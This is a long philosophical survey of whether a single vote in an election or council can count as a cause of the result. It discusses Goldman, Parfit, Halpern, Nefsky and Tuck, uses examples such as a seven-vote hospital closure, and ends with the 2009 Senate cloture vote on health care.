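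Goldman argues that someone who helps bring about a good result earns some moral credit for it. Someone who stays at home while a bad candidate wins may deserve some of the blame, because they could have helped defeat that candidate. Citizens therefore have a reason to vote for the better candidate even when they have almost no chance of being pivotal. But Goldman thinks people should first learn enough to choose well, and he doubts that an uninformed person with no time left to learn has any duty to vote.

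Goldman draws on Mackie's account for the causal part of his argument. In a note to *Why Citizens Should Vote* (1999), he concedes that the account cannot cover all causation, since some causes only make their effects more probable. He thinks this doesn't matter for elections, where some set of votes is always sufficient for the result. He also treats all the votes as simultaneous, so that none comes too late to be a cause.

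The snowbank example favors Goldman's view more than an election does. A tenth person pushing will probably free the car sooner or spare the other nine some effort, while a seventh vote does not close a hospital any faster or more thoroughly than six do. The example still supports the claim that a contribution can be a cause without being necessary, but the driver may be grateful partly for the difference the tenth person made.

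### Nick's defence

Nick asks whether we can hold citizens responsible for what they voted for, which is closer to what the hospital's patients want to know. Many writers accept what the philosopher Christopher Kutz calls the "Individual Difference Principle", that people are responsible for a result only if they individually made a difference to it. Since a single vote in a large country almost never does, recent work has tended to hold citizens responsible as a group. Nick argues that this abandons individual responsibility too soon. Following Wright and the philosopher Derek Parfit, Nick holds that a person can also make a difference as a member of a set, and that the NESS test identifies who belongs to the set.

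This makes each of the seven councillors causally responsible for the closure. Nick says a person is morally responsible only if they also acted voluntarily, had some idea of what might follow, and were able to weigh the risks and benefits. A councillor whom officials had deceived about the proposal could be a cause of the closure without deserving blame for it.

Nick also accepts that people who stayed at home can be causes, a consequence others might find embarrassing. Suppose a town has 100 eligible voters. Forty vote yes, 30 vote no, 30 abstain, and the side with more votes wins. The 40 yes votes alone were not sufficient for victory, because the other 60 people could all have voted no. They were sufficient together with 21 abstentions, since at most 39 people could then have voted no. With only 20 abstentions, the result could have been a 40–40 tie, so each of the 21 was necessary for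 the set to be sufficient. Any of the 30 abstainers could be among the 21, so all of them pass the NESS test. Nick thinks it a major advantage that the account can explain the responsibility of people who fail to vote.

### A safe majority and something better to do

In the best-known objections to Goldman, critics accept, at least for the sake of argument, that every winning vote is a cause, but deny that this is a good reason to vote. Brennan and Sayre-McCord imagine an election in which about 60 per cent of voters will support J, the much better candidate. One of J's supporters could do the community a real but modest service, but only by being out of town on polling day. J's victory matters far more than the service, but J will almost certainly win anyway, while the service depends on this one person, who should surely go. Yet a citizen who aimed to be a cause of the most valuable result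 available would stay and vote.

Brennan and Sayre-McCord accept that J's victory is never quite certain. But they point out that anyone who gives this as a reply is counting the chance that J will lose for lack of one vote, which is the chance of being pivotal. Goldman's argument was supposed to work without counting that chance.

They make the same point with a coastguard station. Seven people are on call when two distress signals come in. A ship with 140 people aboard needs the large rescue boat, which takes a crew of six, and a boat with one person aboard needs the small one, which takes a crew of one. Six should go to the ship and one to the lone person, which saves all 141. But if all seven went to the ship, each would be a cause of saving the 140 by the NESS test, since each belongs to a group of six that is just large enough to crew the large boat. Even if they split the credit equally,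 each would get credit for 20 lives, compared with one for taking the small boat. So if each of the seven wanted as much credit as possible, they would all go to the ship and the lone person would drown.

*Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions*, a 2015 blog post, grants Goldman's causal claim and imagines a demon who will destroy the world unless at least 50 people vote against it, but who will also torture a puppy for every vote against. Suppose you can see that 50 people have already voted against. A fifty-first vote would make you one of the causes of the world's survival, but casting it would be a bad thing to do. The post suggests that the extra vote still wouldn't be worth casting if it only meant giving up a lollipop. If being a superfluous cause had even a tiny fraction of the value of saving the world, it would be worth more than a lollipop, so its value must be close to nothing.

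Goldman mentions a possible solution in a note. One could treat being a partial cause of a good result as an outcome with its own value, and weigh it against everything else. The out-of-town voter could then decide that the service was worth more. This makes the advice sensible, but only if the value of taking part is small and does not grow in proportion to what is at stake. That value would then closely resemble the satisfaction of doing one's duty that Riker and Ordeshook added to the calculus of voting, except that it depends on the better side winning. It might persuade someone to spend half an hour at a polling station, but it would not show that the half-hour did 140 people's worth of good.

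Mladenović and Vasić defend Goldman more directly. They point out that reasoning about pivotal votes would excuse all of J's supporters from voting, not just the one with something useful to do, and they conclude that Goldman's advice is right. But Brennan and Sayre-McCord's voter is relying on the others to turn up. If many of them were likely to stay away for the same reason, J's majority would no longer be safe, each vote would be more likely to be pivotal, and the calculation would start to favour voting.

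Mladenović and Vasić combine Goldman's view with Condorcet's jury theorem. In the theorem's simplest form, voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to pick the better option, so the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group. On this basis, they argue that an informed citizen has a reason to vote. But each extra voter adds less than the one before. They report a calculation by Jason Brennan in which voting costs one dollar and choosing correctly is worth $10 trillion, yet the 100,003rd voter adds less than a dollar of expected value. They reply that less restrictive versions of the theorem need larger electorates, and that every additional voter can still earn moral credit. In the second reply, they assume that such credit is worth having when the vote adds almost nothing, which the out-of-town voter example was meant to put in doubt.

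*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action*, a paper on whether individuals should contribute to collective efforts, treats it as a decisive objection to views like Goldman's that they advise people to take considerable trouble over a result that is already guaranteed, though it mentions the philosopher Julia Nefsky's attempt to build a version without this implication.

### The pull of the winning side

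Nobody can be a cause of something that doesn't happen. Brennan and Sayre-McCord infer that people who want to leave their mark on history, and don't much care how, should vote for whoever is likely to win. Tuck holds a similar view, since he thinks voting is rational only if one's candidate will probably have enough votes to win.

Goldman's view is less open to this objection, because it gives moral credit only for helping to elect the better candidate and assigns blame for joining a bad candidate's landslide. But it can still favour the safer contest. Suppose a citizen can attend only one of two meetings, which are voting on equally good proposals. The first proposal is certain to pass and the second could go either way. A vote for the first is sure to be a cause of something good, while a vote for the second has only about an even chance of that, even though it is the only one of the two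 that might change the result. A citizen who wants to be a cause of something good should therefore attend the first meeting, unless avoiding blame for a defeat matters as much as earning credit for a victory.

Feeling more responsible may also discourage people from voting. If voting makes me a cause of whatever the winner does, and I am not sure which candidate is better, I may prefer to abstain. Brennan and Sayre-McCord think the guilt of having helped the wrong candidate would probably outweigh the pride of having helped the right one. Mladenović and Vasić concede that people may behave this way, and defend Goldman's view only as an account of why they ought to vote.

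Brennan and Sayre-McCord share the intuition that makes Goldman's view attractive. A German who voted for Hitler in July 1932 could not escape blame by pointing out that the Nazis would have done just as well without that vote. They think the voter is to blame mainly for holding such a view, expressing it, and supporting the cause, and would be answerable for all of this even if the Nazis had lost. The seven councillors are likewise answerable for backing the hospital closure, whether or not their votes count as causes. Blaming all seven is therefore weaker evidence for the NESS test than it first seems, because we might blame them just as readily without any view about causation.

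### Jack, Jill and the losing voters

None of these objections shows that a superfluous vote isn't a cause. The out-of-town voter could say without contradiction, "My vote would have been one of the causes of J's victory, and it wasn't worth casting." A challenge to the tests themselves needs a case in which they pick out the wrong causes.

*Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern, 2018) discusses examples that the philosopher Jonathan Livengood offered in 2013. In one, Jack and Jill live in an overwhelmingly Republican district, and neither votes. Jill normally votes Democrat but is disgusted with the process. Jack normally votes Republican and correctly assumes that his side will win without him. Under the 2005 test, both abstentions are causes of the Republican victory, because if enough Republicans had switched sides to make the race close, the Democrat would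 have won if Jack had voted Democrat. The same goes for Jill. It seems fair to say that Jill's abstention helped the Republicans, but very odd to say that Jack's did, since he would have voted for them.

Nick's advantage has the same flaw. The calculation for the town of 100 did not depend on which side the abstainers preferred, so it counts them as causes whether they would have voted yes or no.

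Livengood's other example has three candidates. If A beats B by 17 votes to 2, the two votes for B are not causes of A's victory. But if a third candidate, C, is on the ballot and gets no votes, the 2005 test counts each vote for B as a cause. Suppose eight of A's supporters had switched to C, making the score 9–2–8. If one of B's voters had also switched to C, A and C would have tied on nine, so A's outright win would depend on that person staying with B. Halpern's revised definition avoids this result. Eight of A's voters could have defeated A on their own by switching to B, so B's own voters are not an essential part of any group that would have changed the result.

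For Jack and Jill, Halpern appeals to what is normal for each voter. Voting Democrat would have been very unusual for Jack but ordinary for Jill. In the strict version of the theory, an imagined situation can establish a cause only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened, so Halpern concludes that Jill's abstention is a cause and Jack's is not. In a milder version, causes are graded by how normal the imagined situation is, so on his view both abstentions are causes, but Jill's is a much better one.

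The milder version works well here. The strict one is harder to apply, because Jill's vote would have mattered only if a great many loyal Republicans had switched sides, which would not have been normal for them. It is not clear why Jill's return to her usual party should make the whole imagined election as normal as the real one. The milder version avoids this problem, because Jack's case requires the same mass defection and also an out-of-character vote from Jack.

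Both versions create a problem for Goldman, because normality affects the people who voted as well as those who stayed at home. Halpern accepts that if we treat a staunch supporter's preference as fixed, that person's vote is not a cause of victory. He finds this reasonable because analysts explaining a close vote in Congress point to the members who wavered. But then not every vote for the winner is a cause. A councillor who had wanted a hospital closed for years would be less of a cause of its closure than a colleague who decided that morning, though the patients would have little reason to blame the first councillor any less.

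## The view that the voters decide together and no single vote does

None of the seven councillors could have saved the hospital by switching sides alone, but any two could have done so together, so their votes pass the but-for test only in groups. Some philosophers conclude that the group caused the closure and that no member did so individually. This view keeps the idea that a cause has to make a difference, without implying that nothing caused the closure. It is harder to say which group caused the closure, and what belonging to that group means for each person.

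### Two gunmen

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines two gunmen who shoot him at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him. Parfit holds that an act harms someone only if that person would have been better off without it. By this standard neither gunman harms him, because the other shot would have killed him anyway. If an act can be wrong only because of its own effects, neither gunman acts wrongly, which is absurd. Parfit keeps his standard for harm but rejects the idea that only the effects of single acts matter. He argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. The gunmen together kill him, since he would have lived if neither had fired.

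The same reasoning applies to the councillors. If closing the hospital was wrong, each vote for closure can be wrong because it belongs to the set of votes that closed the hospital. A councillor who says "My vote made no difference" is then correct, but this does not excuse the vote.

This claim is about wrongness and leaves open whether X's shot caused the death. Nick uses the gunmen to argue that each member of such a set is causally responsible for the result, but that conclusion needs further argument. One could agree that both men acted wrongly and still think that the death had a single cause, consisting of two shots. Tomlin (2022), in *Impure Non-Identity Problem*, similarly supposes that five people stab Julius Caesar at once, when one stab would have been enough, and says that they kill him together but that no individual does.

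### One cause with many parts

David Lewis suggested in 1986 that the cause in such cases may be a larger event made up of all the individual ones, which philosophers call their *mereological sum*. The sum of the two shots passes the but-for test, as long as "without the sum" means without either shot. In the same sense, the hospital would have stayed open without the sum of the seven votes.

Schaffer calls this position *collectivism* and counts Mackie among its supporters. That is awkward for Goldman, who relied on Mackie's INUS conditions to argue that every winning vote is a cause. On Schaffer's reading, Mackie also required that a cause not be redundant, that is, that it belong to every minimal sufficient set that actually occurred. In a 7–4 vote, there are seven minimal winning sets of six votes, and each supporter's vote is missing from one of them. Each of the seven votes is therefore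 an INUS condition, but none is a cause by itself. In a 6–5 vote, there is only one such set, so all six winning votes meet this requirement.

Schaffer argues against collectivism by asking what each rock does when two of them shatter a window together. If each does nothing, the pair has a power to which neither rock contributes, which is not how rocks work. If each supplies part of the force, it is hard to see why throwing it wasn't a cause of the breakage, especially since either rock would have broken the window alone. Abizadeh and Vetta (2021), in *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates*, apply this argument to a 3–0 vote under majority rule. No vote is pivotal, but they think each voter helped cause the result, and they cite Schaffer against the suggestion that only the voters as a group did.

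The argument is weaker for votes than for rocks. In a note, Schaffer says he is not relying on any general principle about the causal powers of parts and wholes, only on what rocks are actually like. A quota is a human rule, and there is nothing mysterious about a rule that gives a group a power its members lack. For example, six councillors may be able to close a hospital together even though none of them can close a sixth of it alone. Also, each throw was called a cause in large part because it was enough to produce the result alone, and a single vote is not.

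Each vote still adds one to the tally. A sensible collectivist would accept this and say that each vote is part of the sum, and that the sum causes the result. Halpern's revised definition similarly makes a single vote at 7–4 "part of a cause". Schaffer could answer that such a part is itself a cause, however small, just as the straw that breaks the camel's back is a cause even though it adds only a straw's weight. The two sides then agree about what happened in the council chamber and disagree mainly about how to use the word "cause".

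The choice of word can still affect who is held responsible for the result. If the two throws broke the window only as a pair, Schaffer argues, a court could convict each vandal of nothing worse than attempted vandalism. Schaffer also quotes Honoré's point that calling all the agents together the cause doesn't solve the law's problem, because a court has to establish each agent's responsibility independently unless they acted in concert. Councillors who debate a proposal and then vote on it arguably act in concert, but this is much less true of strangers voting in a national election.

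Collectivism may also owe some of its appeal to wording. Schaffer observes that people think of individual causes when they hear about nine riflemen, and of a collective cause when they hear about one firing squad. Once the squad is the topic, mentioning a single rifleman seems beside the point, but the rifleman's shot is still a cause. "The council closed the hospital" and "these seven people closed the hospital" differ in the same way, but can describe the same vote.

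### Which group?

There is only one pair of gunmen, but a large electorate contains an enormous number of jointly decisive sets of voters. George W. Bush's official margin over Al Gore in Florida in 2000 was 537 votes. The number of Bush voters needed to change that result depends on what they would have done instead, since switching to Gore moves the margin by two votes and abstaining moves it by one.

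| Number of Bush voters | If they had all switched to Gore | If they had all stayed at home |
|---|---|---|
| 268 | Bush wins by 1 | Bush wins by 269 |
| 269 | Gore wins by 1 | Bush wins by 268 |
| 537 | Gore wins by 537 | Tie |
| 538 | Gore wins by 539 | Gore wins by 1 |

Gore would also have won by one vote if 200 Bush voters had switched to him and another 138 had stayed at home, or if 538 people who didn't vote had voted for him.

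Bush received about 2.9 million votes in Florida. The number of possible sets of 269 of those voters has about 1,200 digits, and the number of possible sets of 538 has about 2,240. Every Bush voter belongs to the same number of sets of 269, about one in 10,800 of them. Nothing in the count singles out one of these sets as the real cause.

There may be no fact about which set of voters caused the result. Swanson argues in *Indeterminacy in Causation* that it can be indeterminate whether one thing caused another, and suggests that this offers new ways to think about overdetermination. But it would be strange to tell the hospital's patients that two of the seven councillors closed it and that there is no fact about which two.

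Parfit needs to limit the group, because otherwise it could include anybody. If X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, Parfit would have survived, but Astaire did not help to kill him. Parfit therefore limits the group who together cause a harm to the smallest one whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently, which correctly leaves out Astaire. In an election, though, this also leaves out nearly everyone who voted for the winner. The smallest groups that could have kept the hospital open are pairs, and each pair excludes five other councillors who voted the same way.

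Oddly, these groups also get smaller as the vote gets closer, from six members at 11–0 to two at 7–4 and one at 6–5. At 6–5, all six votes were needed to close the hospital, yet the "group" that closed it is a single councillor, who could be any of the six.

If "smallest" means the fewest people, who belongs to the group that elected Bush can depend on whether the margin is odd or even. With a margin of 537, any set of 269 people who could have made Gore the winner consists entirely of Bush voters. With a margin of 538, it would have taken 270 people, who could have been 269 Bush voters switching sides and one non-voter turning out for Gore. It is hard to believe that one extra vote for Bush would have made non-voters part of the group that elected him.

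Parfit recognised that there may not be one smallest group. In his example, five people carry out a rescue that needs only four. He says that all five save the victims together, and concedes that his definition needs a further claim. One could instead include everyone who belongs to at least one of the smallest groups. At 7–4 there are 21 such groups, all pairs, which together include all seven supporters and none of the opponents. That seems right, but these are also the people whose votes were causes by the NESS test. This repair requires asking whether each vote was essential to some group, which is the kind of question a collectivist hoped to avoid.

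### Groups that are too large

Parfit's own solution depends on what people believe when they act. Suppose a thousand people have each poured a pint of water into a cart for a thousand thirsty men in the desert, and the cart is now full. If a latecomer adds another pint, a pint overflows and the men drink no more. The latecomer's pint makes no difference, but now neither does anyone else's, because if any one of the thousand had kept their pint, the latecomer's would have replaced it. Similarly, a seventh vote for closure means that none of the other six is pivotal, though each would have been without it.

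In Parfit's view, the latecomer counts as a member of the group that helps the men but had no moral reason to join it. He calls a group *too large* if it would have produced as much benefit without one or more of its members. Someone who believes that a group is already too large, or would become so if they joined, has no moral reason to join. This is sensible advice for a voter who could do something useful out of town while a good candidate wins comfortably.

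Parfit states this principle only for benefits, and extending it to harms would have unacceptable results. A gunman who knows that someone else is about to fire a fatal shot would also be joining a group that is too large. If that removed the moral reason not to shoot, both gunmen would be innocent again. Similarly, a councillor who knew that six colleagues were voting for closure would not be to blame for voting for it too. So useless contributions to good and bad results must differ in some further way.

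Intention is one candidate. In a revised text of the same chapter, *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, Parfit considers someone who kills a man whom another person has just poisoned. Parfit says the killer acts wrongly because he is "intentionally" a member of a group who together harm the man. The chapter *Overdetermination and Obligation* rejects Parfit's claim that an act's wrongness depends directly on the effects of a group of acts, and suggests that it depends on the intentions of the people involved. This view condemns both gunmen without having to identify a smallest group. It can also condemn a councillor who voted for closure out of spite, but it would do so just as firmly if the vote had failed and there were no closure to explain.

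### Helping without making a difference

A member of a group can always ask what their own contribution is for if the others will get the same result without it. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, calls this the problem of collective impact. Nefsky answers that people can help to bring about a result without making a difference to whether it happens. Nefsky suggests that many of Hillary Clinton's supporters in 2016 would think of their vote as making some real progress towards getting her elected, without imagining that she might win by one vote, and thinks they would be right about something important.

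Not every contribution helps, however. Fanciullo's *What Is the Point of Helping?* recounts one of Nefsky's examples, in which a driver finds a parking meter paid up until six o'clock, after which parking is free, but adds more money anyway. The police see a time later than six on the meter and don't issue a ticket. The extra money is part of the reason there is no ticket, but adding it was pointless, because the driver was already in no danger of getting a ticket for an unpaid meter.

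As Fanciullo sets out Nefsky's account, an act that could be part of the cause of a result can help bring it about only if, at the time, the result might still fail to happen at least partly for lack of such acts. A vote for Clinton can help as long as she might lose for lack of votes. A fifty-first vote against the demon cannot help if the voter can see that the necessary fifty are already in. Nefsky can therefore say that superfluous votes are sometimes causes without implying, as critics complained Goldman's view did, that people should give something up to cast them. If the hospital vote was a secret ballot whose result was still open, all seven supporters helped to decide it.

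In most elections, a candidate who might lose for lack of votes might also lose by a single vote, so a voter who has a chance to help also has some chance of being pivotal. Wilmers's committee of five is an exception, because exactly two or exactly three yes votes never occur there. No member can ever be pivotal, but the proposal can still fail for lack of yes votes, so by Nefsky's condition each yes vote can help. That seems to describe the committee better than saying its members have no reason to care how they vote. But if the members avoid close votes by talking beforehand, perhaps the talking is what really matters.

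Even if helping gives people a reason to vote, that reason may not be strong. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, applies one of Nefsky's objections to Nefsky's own account. Nefsky had argued that a tiny chance of making a difference often gives someone too weak a reason to act, because a little pleasure or convenience can outweigh it. But Nefsky also accepts that the strength of a reason to help depends on the importance of the result, the size of the contribution and how far the result is still in doubt. Asker argues that this reason is just as easy to outweigh when one person's contribution is minute and the result is nearly settled. If Nefsky insists that the mere possibility of helping always provides a strong reason, a defender of expected value could say the same about the possibility of making a difference.

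Asker's objection seems right about safe seats. It is less clearly right about a close national race, where the result is as uncertain as it could be but each vote is still one among millions. Nefsky's account gives no way to weigh these two facts against each other, whereas an expected-value calculation can at least compare the Pennsylvanian's $9,700 with $15 worth of time.

Nefsky thinks that in cases like climate change, people have an *imperfect* obligation, a term from Kant. They must refrain from driving and flying enough of the time, but need not do so every time. If voting works the same way, a citizen who usually votes does nothing wrong by missing one safe election to do something more useful.

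Fanciullo raises a different objection. Suppose that 10,000 people in the desert need water and you have one pint, as before, but the other 9,999 pints are in a machine that will release either all of them or none. Adding your pint seems pointless, yet people might go thirsty partly because there is too little water in the cart, so Nefsky's condition appears to hold. Nefsky could reply that a machine does not act, and that the condition is about too few *acts*. But suppose instead that 9,999 separate machines each hold one pint, and each is as likely to release it as a person would be. Nefsky's reply implies that your pint cannot help here either, although it could have helped if people had held the other pints. Fanciullo finds it implausible that whether people or machines hold the water should matter so much.

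For votes, Nefsky has a good answer to the case of the single machine. If one shareholder must cast 9,999 votes as a block and you have the only other vote, yours can never be an essential part of a majority, so it cannot be part of the cause. The case of the separate machines is harder to answer, and it also casts doubt on any view on which blame depends on belonging to a group of people. Parfit raises a version of this doubt in *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* when he asks how it can matter morally whether someone produces bad effects jointly with other people or with nature. For that reason, he prefers to judge single acts in some of his cases.

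If ten of the eleven council seats belonged to machines that vote at random, the hospital might close by seven votes to four, with six machines and the one human councillor voting for closure. The councillor would not belong to any group of people who closed it, and could not have kept it open alone. Most of us would probably still blame the councillor, and there is a good reason to that doesn't depend on membership of a group. Ten random votes split evenly about a quarter of the time, so the councillor's vote for closure carried a large risk of deciding the matter.

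## Whether the order of voting or counting singles out the decisive votes

If the eleven councillors declare their votes aloud, one after another, the sixth vote for closing the hospital settles the decision. A seventh vote then seems to contribute nothing. Without an order, the NESS test treats all seven supporters alike, but the order seems to separate the six who closed the hospital from the one who merely agreed with them.

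### Tuck's account of who elected the winner

Richard Tuck defends a view of this kind in *Free Riding* (2008). An election has a threshold, a number of votes at which victory is certain. Runciman's review, *Why Not Eat an Eclair?*, illustrates this with ancient Roman elections, in which people voted in sequence until one candidate was sure of winning. The vote that reached the threshold, the completing vote, elected that candidate, but only because of the votes already there. If a lifeboat takes six people to lift and five are waiting on the beach, nobody would say that the sixth to arrive lifts it alone. Tuck therefore gives full credit to the completing vote and to every earlier vote for the winner, which together can be called the *completing set*. Any later votes for the winner are redundant, like the shot that Tuck's second police officer never had to fire.

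According to Brennan and Sayre-McCord, Tuck thinks each vote in this set "represents" the whole value of the result, not a share of it, but does not possess that value. This at least prevents us from adding up the votes' values, which is how three committee members were credited with saving 30,000 lives.

In a modern election, officials count the ballots after the polls close. At some point in the evening, one candidate's pile reaches the number needed, and Tuck holds that those ballots have "by themselves accomplished the task of electing him". Nobody knows whose ballots they were, so a voter can only ask how likely it is that theirs was among them. Brennan and Sayre-McCord give Tuck's answer as a formula:

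chance of belonging to the completing set = (loser's votes + 1) / winner's votes

Suppose J beats K by 6,000 votes to 3,999. J needed 4,000 votes to beat K's 3,999, so each of J's 6,000 voters has a 4,000/6,000, or 2/3, chance of having helped to elect J. In a presidential election won by 62 million votes to 58 million, the chance is 58/62, or about 0.94. The chance of casting a pivotal vote in a large election is tiny by comparison, so someone looking for a reason to vote would understandably prefer Tuck's number.

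### Four thousand votes or five thousand?

However, the figure of 4,000 is doubtful. Suppose officials count the 9,999 ballots one at a time in random order. When J's pile reaches 4,000, K's will hold about 2,666, and 3,333 ballots will be uncounted. As far as the officials know, those could all be for K, who would then win by almost 2,000 votes. J is certain to win only with more votes than K's pile and the uncounted ballots combined. That takes 5,000 votes, just over half of the total, whatever order the ballots are counted in, so the chance of belonging to the completing set is 5,000/6,000, or 5/6.

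The smaller number depends on treating K's total as already fixed at 3,999. Even if the officials happened to open all of K's ballots first, 2,000 ballots would still be unopened when J's 4,000th vote gave J the lead, and as far as anyone knew, those ballots could reverse it.

Each number is the answer to a sensible question. J would still have won if 2,000 of J's supporters had stayed at home (4,000 to 3,999) or if 1,000 of them had switched to K (5,000 to 4,999). But Tuck's story about piles of ballots is about the moment when a count settles the election, so it supports 5/6.

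| J's votes and K's votes | Chance if K's total is already fixed | Chance in a running count |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 and 4,999 | 1 | 1 |
| 6,000 and 3,999 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 10,000 and 3,999 | 2/5 | 7/10 |
| 10,000 and 0 | 1/10,000 | just over 1/2 |

The two methods give the same figure for a one-vote win, but their figures differ more as the margin grows. This affects one attraction of Tuck's view, which Runciman suggests explains why turnout falls when one side is bound to get nearly all the votes, since most of those votes will be redundant. In a running count, however, more than half of the winner's votes always belong to the completing set, so the explanation works only with the other method's lower figures.

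The choice of method could change whether someone ought to vote. The 10,000–3,999 example comes from Jason Brennan's *Tuck on the Rationality of Voting* (2009), which also describes a person who values belonging to the completing set at $50 and watching the three *Godfather* films on election day at $40. That person should vote only if the chance of belonging is at least 80 per cent. With J heading for a 6,000–3,999 win, a chance of 2/3 makes the vote worth about $33, so the person should watch the films. A chance of 5/6 makes it worth about $42, so the person should vote. It is hard to believe that this decision should depend on how we describe the count.

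Brennan's main objection applies to either figure. Many people want J to win but don't care whether they personally helped. Tuck tells such a person to vote because their vote may be part of something sufficient for J's victory. But given how everyone else is voting, J also wins if that person stays at home, and staying at home saves them time.

The idea of a completing set is harder to apply with three candidates, and the British parliamentary elections Tuck was writing about usually have more than two. Suppose J gets 40 votes, K gets 35 and L gets 25, and the most votes wins. If the officials open J's ballots last, K can no longer catch up after 38 of them. If they open L's ballots last, J leads K by five with 25 ballots to go, and K could still catch up until only four are left. The 21st vote for L then settles the election, but it is strange to credit a vote for L with electing J.

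### Ballots have more than one order

The first person to vote may have their ballot at the bottom of the box, where it may be counted last. As Nick points out, which votes came too late can depend on whether we use the order of casting or the order of counting, and neither seems to be the real order.

In an honest count, all the votes already exist, and the order in which officials open the ballots affects only how soon they know who won. A clerk who picks up one bundle before another surely can't make the people whose ballots are in the first bundle more responsible for the new government.

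Tuck accepts that if there is a recount, the set of ballots that first reaches a majority in the new count is the set that elects the winner, and that the same holds for any further recounts until everyone is satisfied. Amadae, in *Richard Tuck, Free Riding*, similarly remarks that a recount could move a ballot into the efficacious set. Suppose officials recount the 9,999 ballots in a fresh random order and get the same totals. About 830 of J's ballots will drop out of the completing set and about as many will join it. On Tuck's view, more than 1,600 people have switched between electing J and being redundant, though nobody's vote has changed.

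A candidate is not legally elected until an official says so, and the accepted count leads to that announcement. Tuck could make this point in reply, but if the official waits for the last ballot before announcing anything, the whole count leads to the announcement, including the ballots that Tuck calls redundant.

Using the order of casting to identify the decisive votes raises a different problem. Suppose 15,000 people were eligible to vote and nobody could know in advance that only 9,999 would turn up. While the polls were open, J needed 7,501 votes to be certain of winning, and J never had more than 6,000. The election was therefore settled when voting closed rather than when any particular ballot was cast.

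One response is to avoid choosing an order, as Shapley and Shubik's index does by averaging over every possible one. Goldman responds that in most elections the order has no bearing on who caused the result.

### Treating all the votes as simultaneous

Goldman holds that, by convention, all votes in an election count equally, regardless of the order in which they arrive. He applies this even to roll calls in the US Congress, where the clerk keeps calling names after the outcome is clear because, officially, no vote counts until every member has spoken. The seventh vote for a proposal that needs six therefore has the same standing as the first, and all seven are causes.

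A council's rules can affect which votes cause a motion to pass, because they determine when it passes. This differs from a case where one rock breaks a window before another arrives, since agreeing to treat the throws as simultaneous doesn't give the second rock any part in the breakage. If the council's rule is that a motion passes when voting ends with at least six votes in favour, the sixth vote doesn't pass it, but only makes the result easy to predict. If members may change their minds until the chair announces the result, the sixth vote doesn't even make the result certain, because one of the six could still switch sides and the seventh vote would then be needed. Under a rule that voting stops at six, as in Rome, the sixth vote does settle the result, and nobody casts a seventh.

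So Goldman seems right about ordinary elections, and Tuck's account fits procedures that stop once the threshold is reached. Brennan and Sayre-McCord suspect that the two may not disagree, since each could accept the other's account of the cases it fits. But they doubt that Goldman's convention holds as often as he needs, and where it doesn't, they side with Tuck.

Nick considers the awkward consequence that all the winner's voters are causes in a country that counts every ballot before declaring a winner, but only some of them are in a country that declares one as soon as a candidate reaches the threshold. Nick's example is Florida in 2000, where television networks announced that Gore had won, then that Bush had, and withdrew both announcements. It isn't a very good example, because networks have no power to elect anybody. A better one would be a country whose officials could legally declare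 a winner halfway through the count.

Nick accepts the consequence, arguing that what causes a result depends on the process that produces it. Someone who votes for a terrible candidate in the second country is still to blame even if their ballot comes late. Voters cannot be sure their ballots will come late, since a delay in another constituency might put any ballot into the completing set. An extra vote also adds to the margin, and a candidate who wins by a landslide may feel free to behave worse.

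The point about margins is good and doesn't depend on order, but the appeal to risk is weaker. When a delay moves one ballot into the completing set, it pushes another out, and the terrible candidate wins either way. The only risk that matters to the candidate's victims is the chance that the vote is pivotal, meaning that it changes who wins.

Nick also thinks we have moral reasons to prefer systems that wait for the last ballot, because they treat all voters equally. He may be right, but stopping a count once the result is certain doesn't change anyone's chance of affecting who wins, and only keeps some people from thinking that they helped.

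### When later voters know the earlier votes

Order matters much more when people can see how others have voted. In the committee of five, which needs three yes votes, suppose each member who has yet to vote is equally likely to say yes or no. By voting yes instead of no, the first member raises the chance of passage from 5/16 to 11/16. If the first two both say yes, the third can make passage certain, but the chance would still be 3/4 if the third said no. If the first four split evenly, the fifth decides the result. The yes vote that completes the majority can therefore make a modest difference or a total one, depending on when it comes. A member who votes after three others have said yes knows that their own vote cannot change the result.

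The fifty-first voter in the demon's referendum is in the same position. For such cases, *Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions* favours the philosopher Donald Regan's view that people should be ready to coordinate with like-minded others to get the best result they can. Before the vote, that may mean agreeing that fifty people will vote against the demon, but no further coordination is needed once fifty have done so.

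Later voters can also respond to earlier votes, which complicates the but-for test. Suppose the fifth member of a committee dislikes a proposal but has promised the chair to support it if the others split 2–2. The first three members vote yes and the fourth votes no, so the promise doesn't apply. The fifth votes no, and the proposal passes 3–2. If the other four votes are held fixed, each yes vote is pivotal, because switching it would have defeated the proposal. But if the third member had voted no, the fifth would have seen a 2–2 split and voted yes as promised, and the proposal would still have passed.

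A tally can't show an arrangement like this. Goldman mentions in a note to *Why Citizens Should Vote* that members of Congress make all sorts of deals that depend on voting order, but leaves them aside. Leaving them out does no harm when the subject is a secret ballot of millions, but in a legislature such deals may determine whether a close result was ever at risk of going the other way.

### Sixty deciding votes

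In December 2009, Democrats in the US Senate wanted to pass the health care bill that became the Affordable Care Act. Republicans could block a final vote unless 60 of the 100 senators voted to end debate, a step called cloture. On 23 December, 58 Democrats and two independents did so, giving exactly the 60 votes needed. Each of the 60 votes was pivotal, because any one of them could have stopped the bill if it had been a no.

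Opponents of the law used this in later elections. WUSF (2012), a Florida public radio station, reported that a conservative group called Bill Nelson of Florida, Sherrod Brown of Ohio and Bob Casey of Pennsylvania each the deciding vote, while a Republican committee said the same of Debbie Stabenow of Michigan. Blanche Lincoln of Arkansas, who had voted for the bill, said her own vote was the deciding one.

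Jacobson (2010), in *What makes a vote 'the deciding vote'?*, reports that the fact-checking site PolitiFact rated the claim about Russ Feingold of Wisconsin "Barely True". PolitiFact later rated the claim about Bill Nelson "Mostly False" and those about Sherrod Brown and Jeff Merkley "False", though the advertisement about Brown also alleged a "government takeover of health care".

A Republican spokesman told PolitiFact that Michael Bennet of Colorado was the deciding vote "regardless of whether he was first, middle or last to cast his vote". The campaign of Feingold's opponent argued that any of the 60 could have stopped the bill. PolitiFact agreed, but replied that the campaign had called Feingold's *the* deciding vote and not one of 60. That seems right, because a Wisconsin voter who heard the claim would think that Feingold had done something the other 59 had not.

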